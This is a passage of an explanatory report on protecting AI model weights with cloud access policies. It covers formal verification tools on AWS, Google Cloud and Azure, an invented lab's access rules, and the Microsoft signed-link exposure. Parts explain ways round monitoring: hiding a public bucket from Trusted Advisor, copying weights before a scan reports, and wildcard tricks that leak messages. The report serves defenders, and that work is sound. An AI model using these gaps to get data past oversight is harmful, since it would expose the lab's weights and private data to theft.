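      the first characters agree (? agrees with anything)
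      and match(rest of pattern, rest of text)
```

A person can check this definition by reading it, but running it could take exponential time on some patterns. The program Amazon uses takes at most quadratic time. It is 220 lines of Dafny, about half of which exist only to help the proof.

The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a deny overrides any allow and that two stars in a row mean the same as one. But the proofs would be of little use if the specification described the wrong behaviour. The old engine had run for about a decade, and customers depended on everything it did, including undocumented details. Early tests against the old engine found 13 differences, which the team corrected.

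Throughout 2023, Amazon ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, starting with 0.1% of requests and eventually covering all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches. In one, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine counted them. Others involved unusual wildcards and Unicode text. Every mismatch came from an error in the specification, and the team found no errors in the proofs or tools.

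The final version agreed with the old engine on 10<sup>15</sup> live requests, or about eleven and a half days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024, kept the old one running for another month to compare them, and found no differences.

This is strong evidence that the engine follows its specification, but it is less reassuring about checkers. The engine team could read the old source code, yet the team's description of the engine was still wrong in seven ways after extensive testing. Zelkova's formulas are another description of the same policy language, and Chakarov and colleagues did not prove that the formulas match the Dafny specification. A policy like the one on `lab-weights` also depends on wildcards, which were involved in some of the mismatches.

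The proof assumes that 1,557 lines correctly describe how Java's standard libraries behave. It also relies on a compiler that the team tested heavily but did not prove correct. The engine receives the policies and the facts about the request as inputs. If S3 passed it the wrong network name or left out a policy, the engine could follow its specification and still grant access to the wrong person.

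### Cedar's proved translation

Programmers use Cedar, an open-source language developed at AWS, to write access rules for their own applications. Its designers made it easier to analyse than AWS's older policy language. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a compiler that turns Cedar policies into formulas for a solver. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved the translation correct. If the analysis finds no violation of a rule, no request can break that rule, and if it reports a violation, some request does.

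In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets users view their own photos and anyone's public photos. A programmer splits this policy into three simpler ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the programmer limits that rule to other people's photos, the tool proves that the old and new versions are equivalent.

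Cedar's authorization engine, written in Rust, has weaker support because its developers didn't prove the code itself correct. They proved properties of a separate formal model, then ran millions of automated tests to compare the model with the code, according to an overview titled *Cedar*. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), a conference talk, reported that this process had found dozens of bugs in both the model and the code.

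| What must be true | Evidence for AWS access policies | Evidence for Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formulas mean the same as the policies | testing | machine-checked proof |
| The engine follows its specification | machine-checked proof, then comparison on live requests | comparison with a formal model on millions of generated tests |

A lab could use Cedar in an internal website that shows evaluation results to staff and outside testers, but it can't replace its S3 bucket policies with Cedar. The bucket behind the website would still need its own policy, since anyone able to read the bucket directly could bypass the website's rules.

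### Trusting the solver

If a solver returns a false counterexample, an engineer can catch the error by running that request through the policies and seeing that they deny it. A lab most wants to rely on the solver's report that no counterexample exists, but an error in that report is much harder to catch because there is no request to test.

Zelkova's use of several solvers doesn't necessarily catch a mistake by one of them, because in 2018 it took the first answer without comparing it to the others. A lab with only a few rules about its weights could wait until two solvers agreed. Some indirect evidence suggests that solvers are reliable. Dafny also uses them to check proofs, and the live comparison found no faulty proofs in the new engine.

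### Settings the checker could not read

In 2025, researchers at Fog Security found that AWS Trusted Advisor, a service that looks for problems in customers' accounts, could miss a storage bucket that was open to the whole internet. They made a bucket public, then added rules that denied the requests Trusted Advisor used to look up the bucket's settings, and Trusted Advisor gave no warning (Help Net Security, *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*).

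In SecurityWeek's *AWS Trusted Advisor Tricked Into Showing Unprotected S3 Buckets as Secure*, AWS said the buckets had been "incorrectly listed as ignored". Trusted Advisor had never obtained the settings that would have shown they were public, so the failure was in collecting the data, not in a solver's proof.

An attacker would first have needed permission to change the bucket's policy, which a disgruntled employee or someone using stolen credentials might have. They could then have opened a weights bucket to the internet and hidden the exposure from Trusted Advisor at the same time. An engineer could also have hidden an exposed bucket by accident, by writing a deny statement that was too broad.

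Fog Security reported the problem in early May. AWS released an incomplete fix later that month and a full one in late June. AWS's documentation now lists a red alert for when Trusted Advisor lacks permission to check a policy. A lab's own checker should likewise treat any setting it can't read as a failed check.

There are many settings to collect. More than ten affect whether an S3 bucket is exposed, according to a talk summary published by SANS, a security training organisation. Four of them have to be set a particular way before an access control list can make a bucket public, and three others before a policy can.

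### What Access Analyzer leaves out

AWS documents some deliberate gaps in Access Analyzer, which doesn't report access by service principals (the identities that AWS's own services use) or by AWS's internal service accounts. Suppose the policy on `lab-weights` lets an AWS service read the files but doesn't specify which customer the service must be working for. Another customer might then be able to use the service to fetch the lab's files, and Access Analyzer would not report the grant. The lab should check for policy statements like this separately.

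The tool also considers only some of a policy's conditions, mainly those that outsiders can't directly influence. This is less worrying, because AWS designed the tool to minimise missed access, and ignoring a condition that narrows an allow statement usually produces an unnecessary finding rather than a missed one.

An S3 access point is a separate entrance to a bucket, with its own name and policy, and it can belong to another account. AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* explains that the tool doesn't analyse the policy of an access point in another account, because that policy is outside the zone of trust. If the lab's bucket delegates access to such an access point, the tool lists the bucket as public, or as shared with another account if `RestrictPublicBuckets` is on. The lab learns that the access point exists, but has to ask the other account's owner who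 can use it.

Access Analyzer for S3 also needs a separate analyser in every AWS region where the lab has buckets. If a researcher copies the weights to a region without one, the lab gets no findings about the copy, however widely it is shared.

In rare cases, Access Analyzer and Block Public Access give different results because a policy includes an action that S3 doesn't support. AWS recommends deleting that action.

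### Google Cloud and Azure

A lab that rents computing from several providers may keep a copy of its weights with each. A thief needs only one copy, so a proof about the AWS bucket doesn't help if the copy on another cloud is easier to reach. The checker therefore needs a separate model of each provider's access rules.

On Google Cloud, an organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as buckets. A grant at any level also applies to everything below it. Someone with permission to read files throughout a research folder can therefore read a weights bucket inside it, even if the bucket's own policy doesn't mention them.

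Moving a project to another folder can also change who can read its data. The project loses the grants it inherited from the old folder and gains those of the new one, even though nobody has edited the bucket's policy. A checker that runs only when somebody edits a policy would miss this change.

*Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) models these rules for an existing model checker, NuSMV. In one example, Bob can edit everything in a project, while Alice can publish messages only to one topic inside it. The researchers asked whether Alice could publish throughout the project, and NuSMV returned a counterexample showing that she could not.

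Google publishes no formal definition of its rules, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from limited public information. Their three examples come from Google's website and include no conditions. The examples show that the method works, but are much weaker evidence than a comparison with the real engine.

Azure roles list the actions they grant and the exceptions to subtract, and both lists can contain wildcards. In *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, Parisel (2025) presents a program that works out which actions remain:

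```
permissions = (actions that match the grants)
              minus (actions that match the exceptions)
```

The program doesn't need a solver, because Microsoft publishes a catalogue of the possible actions, which contained 15,481 entries when Parisel downloaded it in June 2025. For example, a role that grants everything under `Microsoft.AAD/` except reading and deleting has five permissions left. Parisel found that about half the actions could match an innocent-looking wildcard that reached into an unrelated Azure service.

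A list like this goes out of date when Microsoft adds an action, because an existing wildcard may start to grant it. The lab then has to download the catalogue again and rerun the program. Parisel's test covers only actions that manage Azure resources, and Azure lists actions on stored data separately. The program also shows what a role permits but not who holds it, so it can't list the people who can read the weights.

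| Cloud | Method | Source of the model | Main gap for protecting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | SMT solvers | Amazon staff, with access to the engine | little published testing of how the model handles single policies |
| Google Cloud | model checking | public documentation | examples without conditions |
| Azure | expanding wildcards into a list | Microsoft's catalogue and tests of what Azure accepts | no list of who holds each role |

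Parisel notes that Azure has received little dedicated study compared with AWS. A lab could build its own models of the other clouds with the CloudSec library from Stubbs and colleagues, but it would have to test them without seeing the providers' code.

### Proving who can reach a machine

Access policies decide which requests a storage service accepts. Firewalls and routing tables decide which computers can send data to each other, and they need separate proofs. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, a tool that combines a formal description of how AWS's network components work with a snapshot of how a customer has connected them. Tiros sends no data over the network.

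Tiros can check whether anyone on the internet can log in to a lab's serving machines by representing the network as a graph. Each machine, router or gateway is a point, and each connection that data might take is an arrow. Tiros represents the data as a packet whose addresses and ports are variables. Rules exclude arrows that the packet can't use, for instance because a firewall blocks its port. The solver then looks for a packet and a path it can take from the internet to a serving machine.

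The faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds per snapshot on 10,000 snapshots of real networks. It also handled most artificial networks of 100,000 machines, but took almost an hour on one with only 10,000 machines and a vast number of possible paths. AWS offers this kind of check through its VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses the Tiros model, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*.

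Microsoft built a similar tool for Azure, SecGuru, which checks the rules on individual routers and firewalls. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, explain that some of these devices follow the same rule as AWS policies, in which any deny overrides every allow. Routers instead apply the first rule that matches, so the order matters. If P(1) means that the router lets a packet through, the formula is:

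```
P(i) = rule(i) or P(i+1),         if rule i allows traffic
P(i) = (not rule(i)) and P(i+1),  if rule i denies traffic
P(n+1) = false,                   after the last of n rules
```

SecGuru checks a device's rules against an engineer's list of traffic that the device must allow or block. It can also show exactly which traffic a proposed change would newly allow or block. Jayaraman and colleagues report that Azure used it continuously on thousands of devices. Unlike Tiros, SecGuru doesn't trace paths across a whole network. For a lab with its own data centre, *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how another tool, Batfish, can trace traffic between AWS and a company's own network.

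### Why a lab needs both proofs

Suppose Tiros proves that nobody on the internet can reach the lab's machines, but the bucket policy contains the `IfExists` mistake. A thief with the `serving` role's credentials can then request the weights directly from S3 over the public internet. The request never enters the lab's network, so the network proof is true but doesn't protect the weights.

Suppose the bucket policy correctly accepts only the `serving` role on the lab's network, but one serving machine allows remote logins from the internet. An attacker who breaks into that machine can read the weights with requests that satisfy the policy, even though the proof about the policy is true.

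The network condition in the bucket policy connects the two proofs. Zelkova can prove that the policy allows reads only through `vpc-lab`, and Tiros can prove that outsiders can reach that network only through the interface that serves users. Together, the proofs rule out both thefts, provided the interface can't be used to take over a machine.

The lab also has to check how data can leave. By default, the endpoint that connects its private network to S3 can carry requests to other customers' buckets. An attacker who controlled a serving machine could upload the weights to their own bucket, even if the machine had no route to the public internet. The lab can block this by restricting which buckets the endpoint may reach.

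### When allowed requests combine to leak data

Even with correct policies and networks, data can reach the wrong person through a series of permitted steps. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) studies this problem in AWS's service for connected devices such as locks and smoke detectors. The paper's tool uses a solver to work out which devices can send messages to which others, then looks for chains that carry information from a protected device to an untrusted one.

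They also describe an attack that a model of the policy language alone could miss. A policy lets each device subscribe to a channel with the device's own name, and forbids any device from calling itself `private`. An attacker names a device `#`. The authorization engine treats `#` as an ordinary character and allows a subscription to `/#`, but the messaging service treats `#` as a wildcard for every channel, so the attacker receives the private messages too.

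A lab's storage could have a similar chain. Suppose the `training` role can read the `lab-weights` bucket and write to a results bucket that an outside testing firm can read. None of these permissions lets the firm read `lab-weights`, but a bug in the training program could save a copy of the model in the results bucket. A tool that traced these flows would find the connection. Many research programs need to read sensitive files and write results, though, so the lab would have to decide which connections to remove and which programs to trust.

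## Writing a lab's access rules and checking every change

A lab has to state what access it intends to allow before it can check its configuration against that intent. An AWS product director said in IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) that the customer knows what access it intends.

But that knowledge may not be written down. *Reparo* (2026) describes authorization requirements as often complex and incompletely documented. According to *CloudFix* (2025), administrators commonly start with overly broad permissions, such as allowing every S3 action, to avoid breaking anything, and narrow them later. If nobody narrows them, a later engineer may assume the lab intended the broad access.

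### Five rules for an invented lab

The lab in this example is invented. It keeps weights in the bucket `lab-weights`, evaluation results in `lab-evals` and drafts in `lab-drafts`. Each bucket has its own account inside the lab's organisation, `o-lab`. The security team has written five rules:

1. Nobody outside the organisation can read the weights.
2. Only the roles `training` and `serving` can read the weights.
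3. No person can read the weights without a second person's approval.
4. Only the evaluation team and one outside tester can read evaluation results, and the tester's access ends on 31 March 2027.
5. Drafts stay inside the organisation until the lab releases them.

Each rule needs a boundary, a formula that is true for every acceptable request. In the formulas below, `reads(B)` is true if a request would return the contents of a file in bucket B, including any older version of the file. S3 has a separate permission for reading older versions, so a boundary that mentions only `getObject` would miss those requests.

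### Keeping outsiders away from the weights

Policies can express the first rule, because AWS can tell which organisation a requester's account belongs to:

```
Y1 = reads(lab-weights) implies (orgExists and org = "o-lab")
```

The lab can enforce it with a resource control policy. The sample in AWS's *Introducing resource control policies (RCPs)* denies any S3 request that meets both of these conditions:

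- The requester's organisation is missing or is not the customer's own.
- The request does not come from an AWS service.

The sample uses `IfExists`, the ending that let a thief in when it appeared in the lab's allow statement. In a deny statement it has the opposite effect, because a request with no organisation field meets the condition and AWS refuses it.

The sample still doesn't quite guarantee the rule. If a solver compared the requests that the sample leaves open with Y1, it could return this counterexample:

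```
a = "getObject"
r = "lab-weights/model-7/part-1"
orgExists = false
fromAwsService = true
```

The request would succeed only if another policy allowed it. The exemption exists so that AWS services can do jobs such as writing logs to a bucket. AWS suggests that customers may want to let services in only when acting on the customer's behalf. If no service needs to read the weights, the lab can drop the exemption for that bucket.

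Access Analyzer's external findings are a good check for this rule when the zone of trust is the whole organisation. The rule still depends on each employee's credentials being held only by that employee, and on nobody moving the weights to an account outside the limit.

### Limiting the weights to two roles

The boundary for the second rule is short:

```
Y2 = reads(lab-weights) implies (p = "training" or p = "serving")
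```

The lab needs a deny statement that covers everyone except the two roles, because an allow statement for those roles wouldn't keep others out. The best place for the deny statement is a resource control policy on the weights account, where someone who can edit the bucket's policy can't remove it. According to AWS, these policies restrict even an account's root user.

The lab can prove the rule from the deny statement alone, without first collecting thousands of identity-based policies. The solver looks for a request that breaks Y2 but doesn't match the deny statement. If none exists, the statement denies every forbidden read, and no allow statement can override it. But resource control policies don't restrict the service-linked roles that some AWS services use, so the lab has to look for those separately.

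The internal access findings provide a second check and should list only `training` and `serving`. Neither check covers who can take on those two roles.

### Requiring a second approval

Policies can express only part of the third rule. A request has fields for the requester, the time and the network, but AWS has no way of knowing whether a colleague agreed to it. The lab can write a program that handles approvals, give it a role called `approvals`, and make it the only route by which a person can get at the weights:

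1. An engineer asks for access and gives a reason.
2. A second person approves the request.
3. The program takes on the role `training` and gives the engineer temporary credentials that expire after an hour.

The boundary applies to the trust policies of the two roles. Here `machines` stands for the AWS service that gives roles to virtual machines:

```
Y3 = takesOn("training" or "serving") implies
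     (p = "approvals" or p = "machines")
```

The lab can compare each new version of the trust policies with Y3 before the new version takes effect. It also has to stop people from starting their own machine with the role `training`. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* includes a reference policy for this, which forbids giving any role from a sensitive group to a machine or program. In AWS's example, a developer's new policy allows giving one of these roles to a machine or program, so the check fails.

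These proofs show that a person has to go through the approvals program, but not that a second person approved the request. Every policy check still passes if the program lets engineers approve their own requests or if one person controls two employee accounts. Anyone who can change the program's code can skip the approval, so the lab has to protect that code as carefully as the bucket.

### Sharing evaluation results until a set date

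Suppose the outside tester uses the role `tester` in account 444. Policies can express the whole of the fourth rule, including the date:

```
Y4 = reads(lab-evals) implies
     (p = "eval-team"
      or (p = "444/tester" and time < 1 April 2027))
```

AWS says Zelkova's solvers can reason about dates. If an engineer left the end date out of the policy, the solver could return a request that the tester makes on 2 April 2027. With the date in the policy, the access ends even if nobody removes it. The lab can compare the bucket's policy with Y4 before deployment, and afterwards the external findings should show only account 444.

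This rule conflicts with AWS's sample limit, which covers every S3 bucket in the accounts where it applies. If the lab attached the sample to the whole organisation, AWS would refuse the tester too. The lab could attach the strict version to the weights account and a version that exempts `444/tester` to the evaluation account.

The date stops new reads, but the tester keeps anything downloaded before it. The testing firm also decides which of its staff can use the role.

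### Keeping drafts private until release

For the last rule, the lab can give each file a label, which AWS calls a tag. The tag `status` has the value `released` once a draft is public:

```
Y5 = reads(lab-drafts) implies
     ((orgExists and org = "o-lab")
      or (statusExists and status = "released"))
```

A draft with no tag stays private. If an engineer drops the tag condition, comparing the new policy with an earlier one can catch the change. In a similar example from AWS's article on custom checks, the old policy let users start and stop only machines tagged with their own names. The new policy left out that condition and failed the check.

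The proof assumes that the tags are right. If somebody marks the wrong draft as released, outsiders can read it even though the policy still satisfies Y5. The lab therefore has to restrict who can change tags, and it can check that restriction the same way it checks read access.

With Block Public Access on, S3 would reject this design's policy. A policy that lets everyone read files with a certain tag counts as public, because the tag doesn't limit who can read them. It would be simpler for the lab to copy each released paper to a separate public bucket and never open `lab-drafts` to outsiders. The boundary then needs only its first condition, but the lab still relies on somebody copying the right file.

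### Checking a change before it takes effect

Many companies describe their cloud settings in text files, and a program creates or changes the resources to match. This is called infrastructure as code. A new policy then starts as a proposed edit to a file, which a checker can examine before it affects anything. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three checks, all built on Zelkova:

- **New access:** Does the policy allow anything that a reference policy does not? A boundary such as Y4 can be the reference.
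- **Specified access:** Does the policy allow any action on a list, or any access to a listed resource? The lab could list `lab-weights` and run this check on every identity-based policy except those of the two approved roles.
- **Public access:** Could the policy make a resource public? AWS supports this check for buckets, access points, encryption keys and the trust policies of roles, among others.

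AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the console's check for new access compares an edited policy with its existing version. If the existing version already lets a contractor read the weights, an edit that keeps this mistake grants no new access and passes the check. Comparing the edited policy with a fixed boundary instead catches the mistake, however long it has been there.

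In AWS's worked example, the checks run whenever an engineer proposes a change, and a program posts any failure as a comment on the proposal. The checks run again before deployment, which goes ahead only if they pass. Two AWS employees, Jeremiah Dunham and Mitch Beaumont, demonstrated a similar pipeline in a talk, according to an automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. When Beaumont added an outside account to a bucket's policy, the check failed. The pipeline was set up to have an AI model then draft a repair for the developer. A lab could use such suggestions without trusting the model on security, because the revised policy has to pass the same checks. The model might still remove access that the serving machines need, so the lab should also check that the policy grants that access.

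The checks examine only the policies they receive and can't look up whether an account belongs to an organisation. AWS says they therefore can't compare access by the requester's organisation or account when a policy puts these in its conditions, which rules out a direct comparison with Y1 or Y5. The engineer can instead list the lab's accounts as principals, as Beaumont did, and update the list when the lab opens a new account. AWS also says that one of its tools, which extracts policies from infrastructure files, finds only some kinds of resource-based policy, so a passing result may not cover every policy in the file.

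An engineer could also skip the pipeline and edit a policy in the console. The lab can prevent this with a service control policy that lets only the pipeline's role change policies on the three buckets. AI agents may attempt such edits too. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that uses automated reasoning to block an agent's tool calls (actions it tries to take through other software) when they break a company's rules.

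### Limits across the whole organisation

People can still save a bad bucket policy when a resource control policy is in place. In AWS's demonstration of its sample resource control policy, a developer saves a bucket policy that grants access to an outside account, but AWS refuses the request when that account tries to read a file.

The files are safe, but the grant still exists and will take effect if somebody removes the limit. The lab should therefore fix policies that grant access which a limit is blocking. AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts, can warn a customer when somebody changes or removes a resource control policy outside Control Tower.

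Block Public Access, by contrast, rejects any policy that grants public access. AWS introduced an organisation-wide version on 26 November 2025, and new accounts inherit it, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025). While the organisation-wide policy is active, administrators of individual accounts can't turn the block off.

| Control | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
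| --- | --- | --- |
| Check before deployment | A bad policy reaching the cloud through the pipeline | Edits made outside the pipeline, or access that depends on policies the check never received |
| Organisation-wide Block Public Access | Public access to a bucket | Access by one wrong account |
| AWS's sample resource control policy | Reads by outsiders, whatever the bucket's policy allows | Reads by the wrong insider |
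| Scan afterwards | Nothing until somebody acts on the finding | Copying in the meantime |

### What a thief could copy before a scan finishes

Access Analyzer normally updates its external findings within 30 minutes of a change to a bucket's policy or access control list. According to AWS, it can take up to six hours after a change to an account's Block Public Access settings. AWS also says that a change to a resource control policy doesn't trigger a scan, so Access Analyzer picks it up in its next periodic scan, within 24 hours. The same limit applies in the rare cases where Access Analyzer isn't notified of a policy change.

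How much a thief could copy in that time depends on the connection. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the thief can download at either 1 or 10 gigabits per second. These figures are assumptions for the sake of the example. Ten gigabits is 1.25 gigabytes, so in 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, the faster connection could carry 2,250 gigabytes:

| What changed | Longest normal delay | Copied at 1 gigabit per second | Copied at 10 gigabits per second |
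| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket policy or access control list | 30 minutes | 0.225 TB | 2.25 TB |
| Account's Block Public Access settings | 6 hours | 2.7 TB | 27 TB |
| Resource control policy | 24 hours | 10.8 TB | 108 TB |

The thief would need about 27 minutes to copy the whole model on the faster connection and almost four and a half hours on the slower one. In five of the six cases in the table, the thief would therefore have enough time to take all of it. Smaller files leave even less time to react. A gigabyte of evaluation results would take eight seconds on the slower connection.

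The delays are upper limits. In Beaumont's demonstration, the first findings appeared within seconds of switching on a new analyser. But somebody has to read the finding and close the access, which could take hours at night. Scans are useful for finding mistakes that nobody has exploited yet, but to protect the weights, the lab needs the controls that act before or during a request.

After fixing a policy, an engineer can ask for an immediate rescan to confirm that the access is gone.

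### Exceptions and archived findings

A reviewer can write an archive rule that automatically archives every finding that matches its criteria, instead of archiving findings about intended access one at a time. AWS notes that such a rule can also apply to existing findings.

A loose archive rule can hide a real mistake. Suppose a rule archives every finding about `lab-evals` because the lab knows the tester has access. If an engineer later mistypes the account number, the rule will archive that finding too, and reviewers won't see it among the active findings. The rule should specify the bucket, the tester's account and the permitted actions. Beaumont also adds a condition that public access is false, so that a rule can't hide a public bucket.

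Exceptions in the policies themselves are easier to control if they have an end date, as the tester's does. Each one should also go into the written boundary. Otherwise the check will fail on every later change to that policy, and engineers may get used to overriding it.

### Emergency access

Suppose the serving machines lose access to the weights overnight. The engineer on call has to repair the access configuration but probably doesn't need to read the weights. The lab could give that engineer a role that can only restore the last approved version of the access policies, because an engineer who could edit the policies freely could grant themselves access to the weights.

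A mistake in a resource control policy is harder to repair, because even the root user of the affected account has to obey it. Only the organisation's management account, or an account it has delegated that power to, can be used to change the policy. Anyone with the credentials for either account can remove all the limits in this example, so the lab could require two people to retrieve the credentials and set up an alert for whenever anyone uses them. AWS also advises customers to try such policies on test accounts first and to check the logs for requests that the policies deny.

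When a lab removes the organisation-wide block on public access, each account goes back to its own earlier settings, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*. If an administrator turned off one account's block years ago, buckets in that account could become public again. The lab can avoid this by also turning on the block for each account and bucket.

### Regions and rules that go out of date

The lab needs an external analyser in each AWS region it uses, but not every region has had the same tools. AWS's custom policy checks were not available in its China regions in June 2024 (AWS, 2024). Organisation-wide analysers became available there only in January 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon IAM Access Analyzer now supports organization-wide analyzers* (2026). The lab can block S3 in regions it doesn't need, which is safer than relying on staff to add an analyser to each.

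Access can also change without the lab editing anything. AWS publishes ready-made policies that customers can attach to their own roles, and when AWS updates one, the change applies to everyone who has it (AWS). One of these policies, `ReadOnlyAccess`, lets its holder read any object in any bucket. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* page records 113 versions of the policy since 2019, the latest from 30 October 2026.

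If the lab attached this policy to an auditor's role, only the deny statement would keep the auditor away from the weights. When AWS updates the policy, no engineer proposes a change, so the checks before deployment don't run. The lab should also run them on a schedule, using the current text of every policy.

Permissions can outlast the work that needed them. Since May 2026, AWS Security Hub has listed unused permissions, roles and credentials from across an organisation in one place, according to AWS (2026). Beaumont recommends starting with access that nobody has used for a year and then shortening the period. A 30-day limit can flag as unused the permissions of jobs that run once a month, and removing those permissions would break the jobs.

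The written rules also need updating. When the lab creates a bucket for its next model, somebody has to add that bucket to Y1 and Y2.

### What companies report about the workload

AWS publishes statements from several customers. GoTo, a software company, runs the custom checks in its deployment pipeline, and a finding automatically starts an approval process. GoTo says handling builds, deployments, exceptions and repairs now takes minutes instead of days. USAA, a US financial company, reviews public and cross-account access before it deploys changes. AWS chose these statements to promote its product, and they don't include counts of false alarms or missed mistakes.

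Stedi's engineers already reviewed each other's policy changes, with particular attention to security, but they wanted proof that they hadn't made an error, so Stedi built its own checker (Jeon and colleagues). The checker's "inconclusive" results led to the most improvements in Stedi's policies. They also took the most work, because the checker didn't show which part of a policy had caused the result and engineers had to find it by trial and error. AWS's checks identify the statement responsible, but they report only one at a time.

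Findings can pile up quickly even in a little-used account. In Beaumont's demonstration, a single account that he said he hardly used had 55 external findings within minutes. More followed, until one archive rule for a known administrative role reduced the list to 31. These findings were correct, because the policies did allow the access, but the owner already knew about it. A reviewer has to deal with such findings as well as any false alarms from the solver.

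The best figures on error rates are still those for Amazon's Security Invariants, which are low. They come from Amazon's own services, so another company may have higher error rates.

An AI lab's weights should produce far fewer findings than a typical account, because the rules allow only two readers, so a person could read every new finding about the weights without using archive rules. Drafts are harder to check, since hundreds of researchers may legitimately read them and a list of those readers would do little to show which of them should not have access. Internal analysis cost $9 per resource per month in 2025, according to Kazuya, or $27 a month for the invented lab's three buckets.

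## Shared links, leaked keys and stolen accounts

Suppose the invented lab has proved that only `training` and `serving` can read `lab-weights`, and suppose AWS decides real requests as the proof predicts. An intruder can still read the weights by using somebody else's credentials to make a request that the policies are meant to allow. On some storage services, an intruder may need only a bearer token, which is a link or secret that gives access to anyone who holds it.

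### How a signed link works

A signed link lets a researcher share files with someone who has no account. Microsoft's version, for its Azure storage, is called a shared access signature, or SAS. It is a web address with extra fields at the end. In simplified form, a link to one of the lab's evaluation files might contain:

```
file        = lab-store/evals/results.csv
scope       = this file only
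permissions = read
expiry      = 1 April 2027
signature   = sign(account key, all the fields above)
```

The account key is a secret that gives full access to a storage account, which can hold many containers, Azure's equivalent of buckets. Azure has the same key, so it can recalculate the signature when a request arrives. If somebody has changed the expiry date, the signatures won't match and Azure will refuse the request. Azure's rule is roughly:

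```
allowed = the signature matches the fields
          and the time is before the expiry
          and the file is within the scope
          and the action is one of the permissions
```

Unlike the formula for a bucket policy, this one has no variable *p* for the principal, so access doesn't depend on who is asking. If the outside tester forwards the link to a friend, the friend can use it too. The lab can restrict the link to certain internet addresses, but it has to remember to set that restriction for each link.

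When a user creates this kind of link, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link on the user's computer, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Azure doesn't record these links, so an administrator can't look up how many there are or who has them.

A storage account can appear private when it isn't. A solver could correctly prove that the account refuses every anonymous request, even though a link in somebody's inbox opens every file. Microsoft warned in September 2023 that intruders may create powerful, long-lasting links to keep their access, according to TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data*.

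S3 has a similar feature, the presigned URL, but AWS treats a request made with one as coming from whoever signed it, so the bucket's policies still apply. If `lab-weights` denies every read from outside the lab's network, AWS will refuse a stranger who opens such a link at home.

### The Microsoft link that was valid until 2051

On 20 July 2020, a signed link appeared in a public repository that Microsoft's AI research division kept on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers shared the link so readers could download open-source training data and models for image recognition.

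The link covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz, which found the link, reported that the private data included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said that the two employees had since left, and that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

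The original link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody replaced it with one that was valid until 6 October 2051. The signature covers the expiry date, so changing the date would have required signing a new link, and whoever signed it could also have narrowed its scope. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later. By then the account had been open for almost three years, though neither company says when the backups were added to it.

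The link also gave full control, so a stranger could have changed or deleted the files. The models were in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. An attacker could have replaced them with malicious copies and gained access to the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Neither company reported that anyone had done this, but Wiz researcher Shir Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and used the link.

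Microsoft said that neither Azure storage nor its signed links had a vulnerability, and that people need to manage links as carefully as other secrets. Wiz argued that companies should never use links signed with the account key to share files with outsiders, because nobody can keep track of these links. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said that such cases were becoming harder to monitor as more teams shared huge amounts of data, according to The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*.

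For model weights, Wiz's advice is safer. Microsoft's approach works only if every researcher sets every field correctly on every link, and one mistake can expose a whole account. Microsoft itself had another such link in public that September, which Trend Micro found in the installation details for Microsoft's PC Manager program. The link let anyone read, write, delete and list files in a whole container, and was valid until March 2024.

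### Checks that could have caught the link

A proof about the storage account's settings would not have revealed the link, but simpler checks could have prevented or found it.

Microsoft could have forbidden such links. Wiz suggests either turning them off for each storage account or blocking the operation that gives users the account key. The second method also requires replacing the existing keys, so that old links stop working. An administrator can't list every link, but can check which accounts accept them and which roles can fetch the key. Parisel's program for Azure roles could help with checking the roles, because it lists every management action that a role permits.

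Limiting how long links last would also have helped. Microsoft recommends an hour or less, but Azure sets no upper limit on links signed with the account key. Wiz describes two alternatives that give a company more control:

| Kind of link | Longest life | How the company can control it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account SAS, the kind Microsoft's researchers used | No limit | Only by replacing the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with it |
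| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Set in the policy | By changing or removing a policy kept on the server |
| User delegation SAS | 7 days | Through the company's identity system, which shows who created the link |

A seven-day limit would have ended the 2020 link by 27 July of that year, but the researchers would then have needed a new link every week to keep the public download working. Putting the public models in their own storage account, as Wiz recommends, would have been better. Microsoft could then have restricted the private account to its own network. Azure applies such restrictions to signed links too, but on an account that also held the public models, they would have blocked the public download.

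A short expiry time does less to protect model weights. In the earlier example, a thief with the faster connection could copy the whole model before a one-hour link expired, while a thief with the slower one would get less than a quarter of it.

Microsoft also regularly rescans all its public repositories for keys and signed links. One of these scans detected this link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. It says it has since fixed the cause and expanded GitHub's scanning to flag any link that may last too long or grant too much access.

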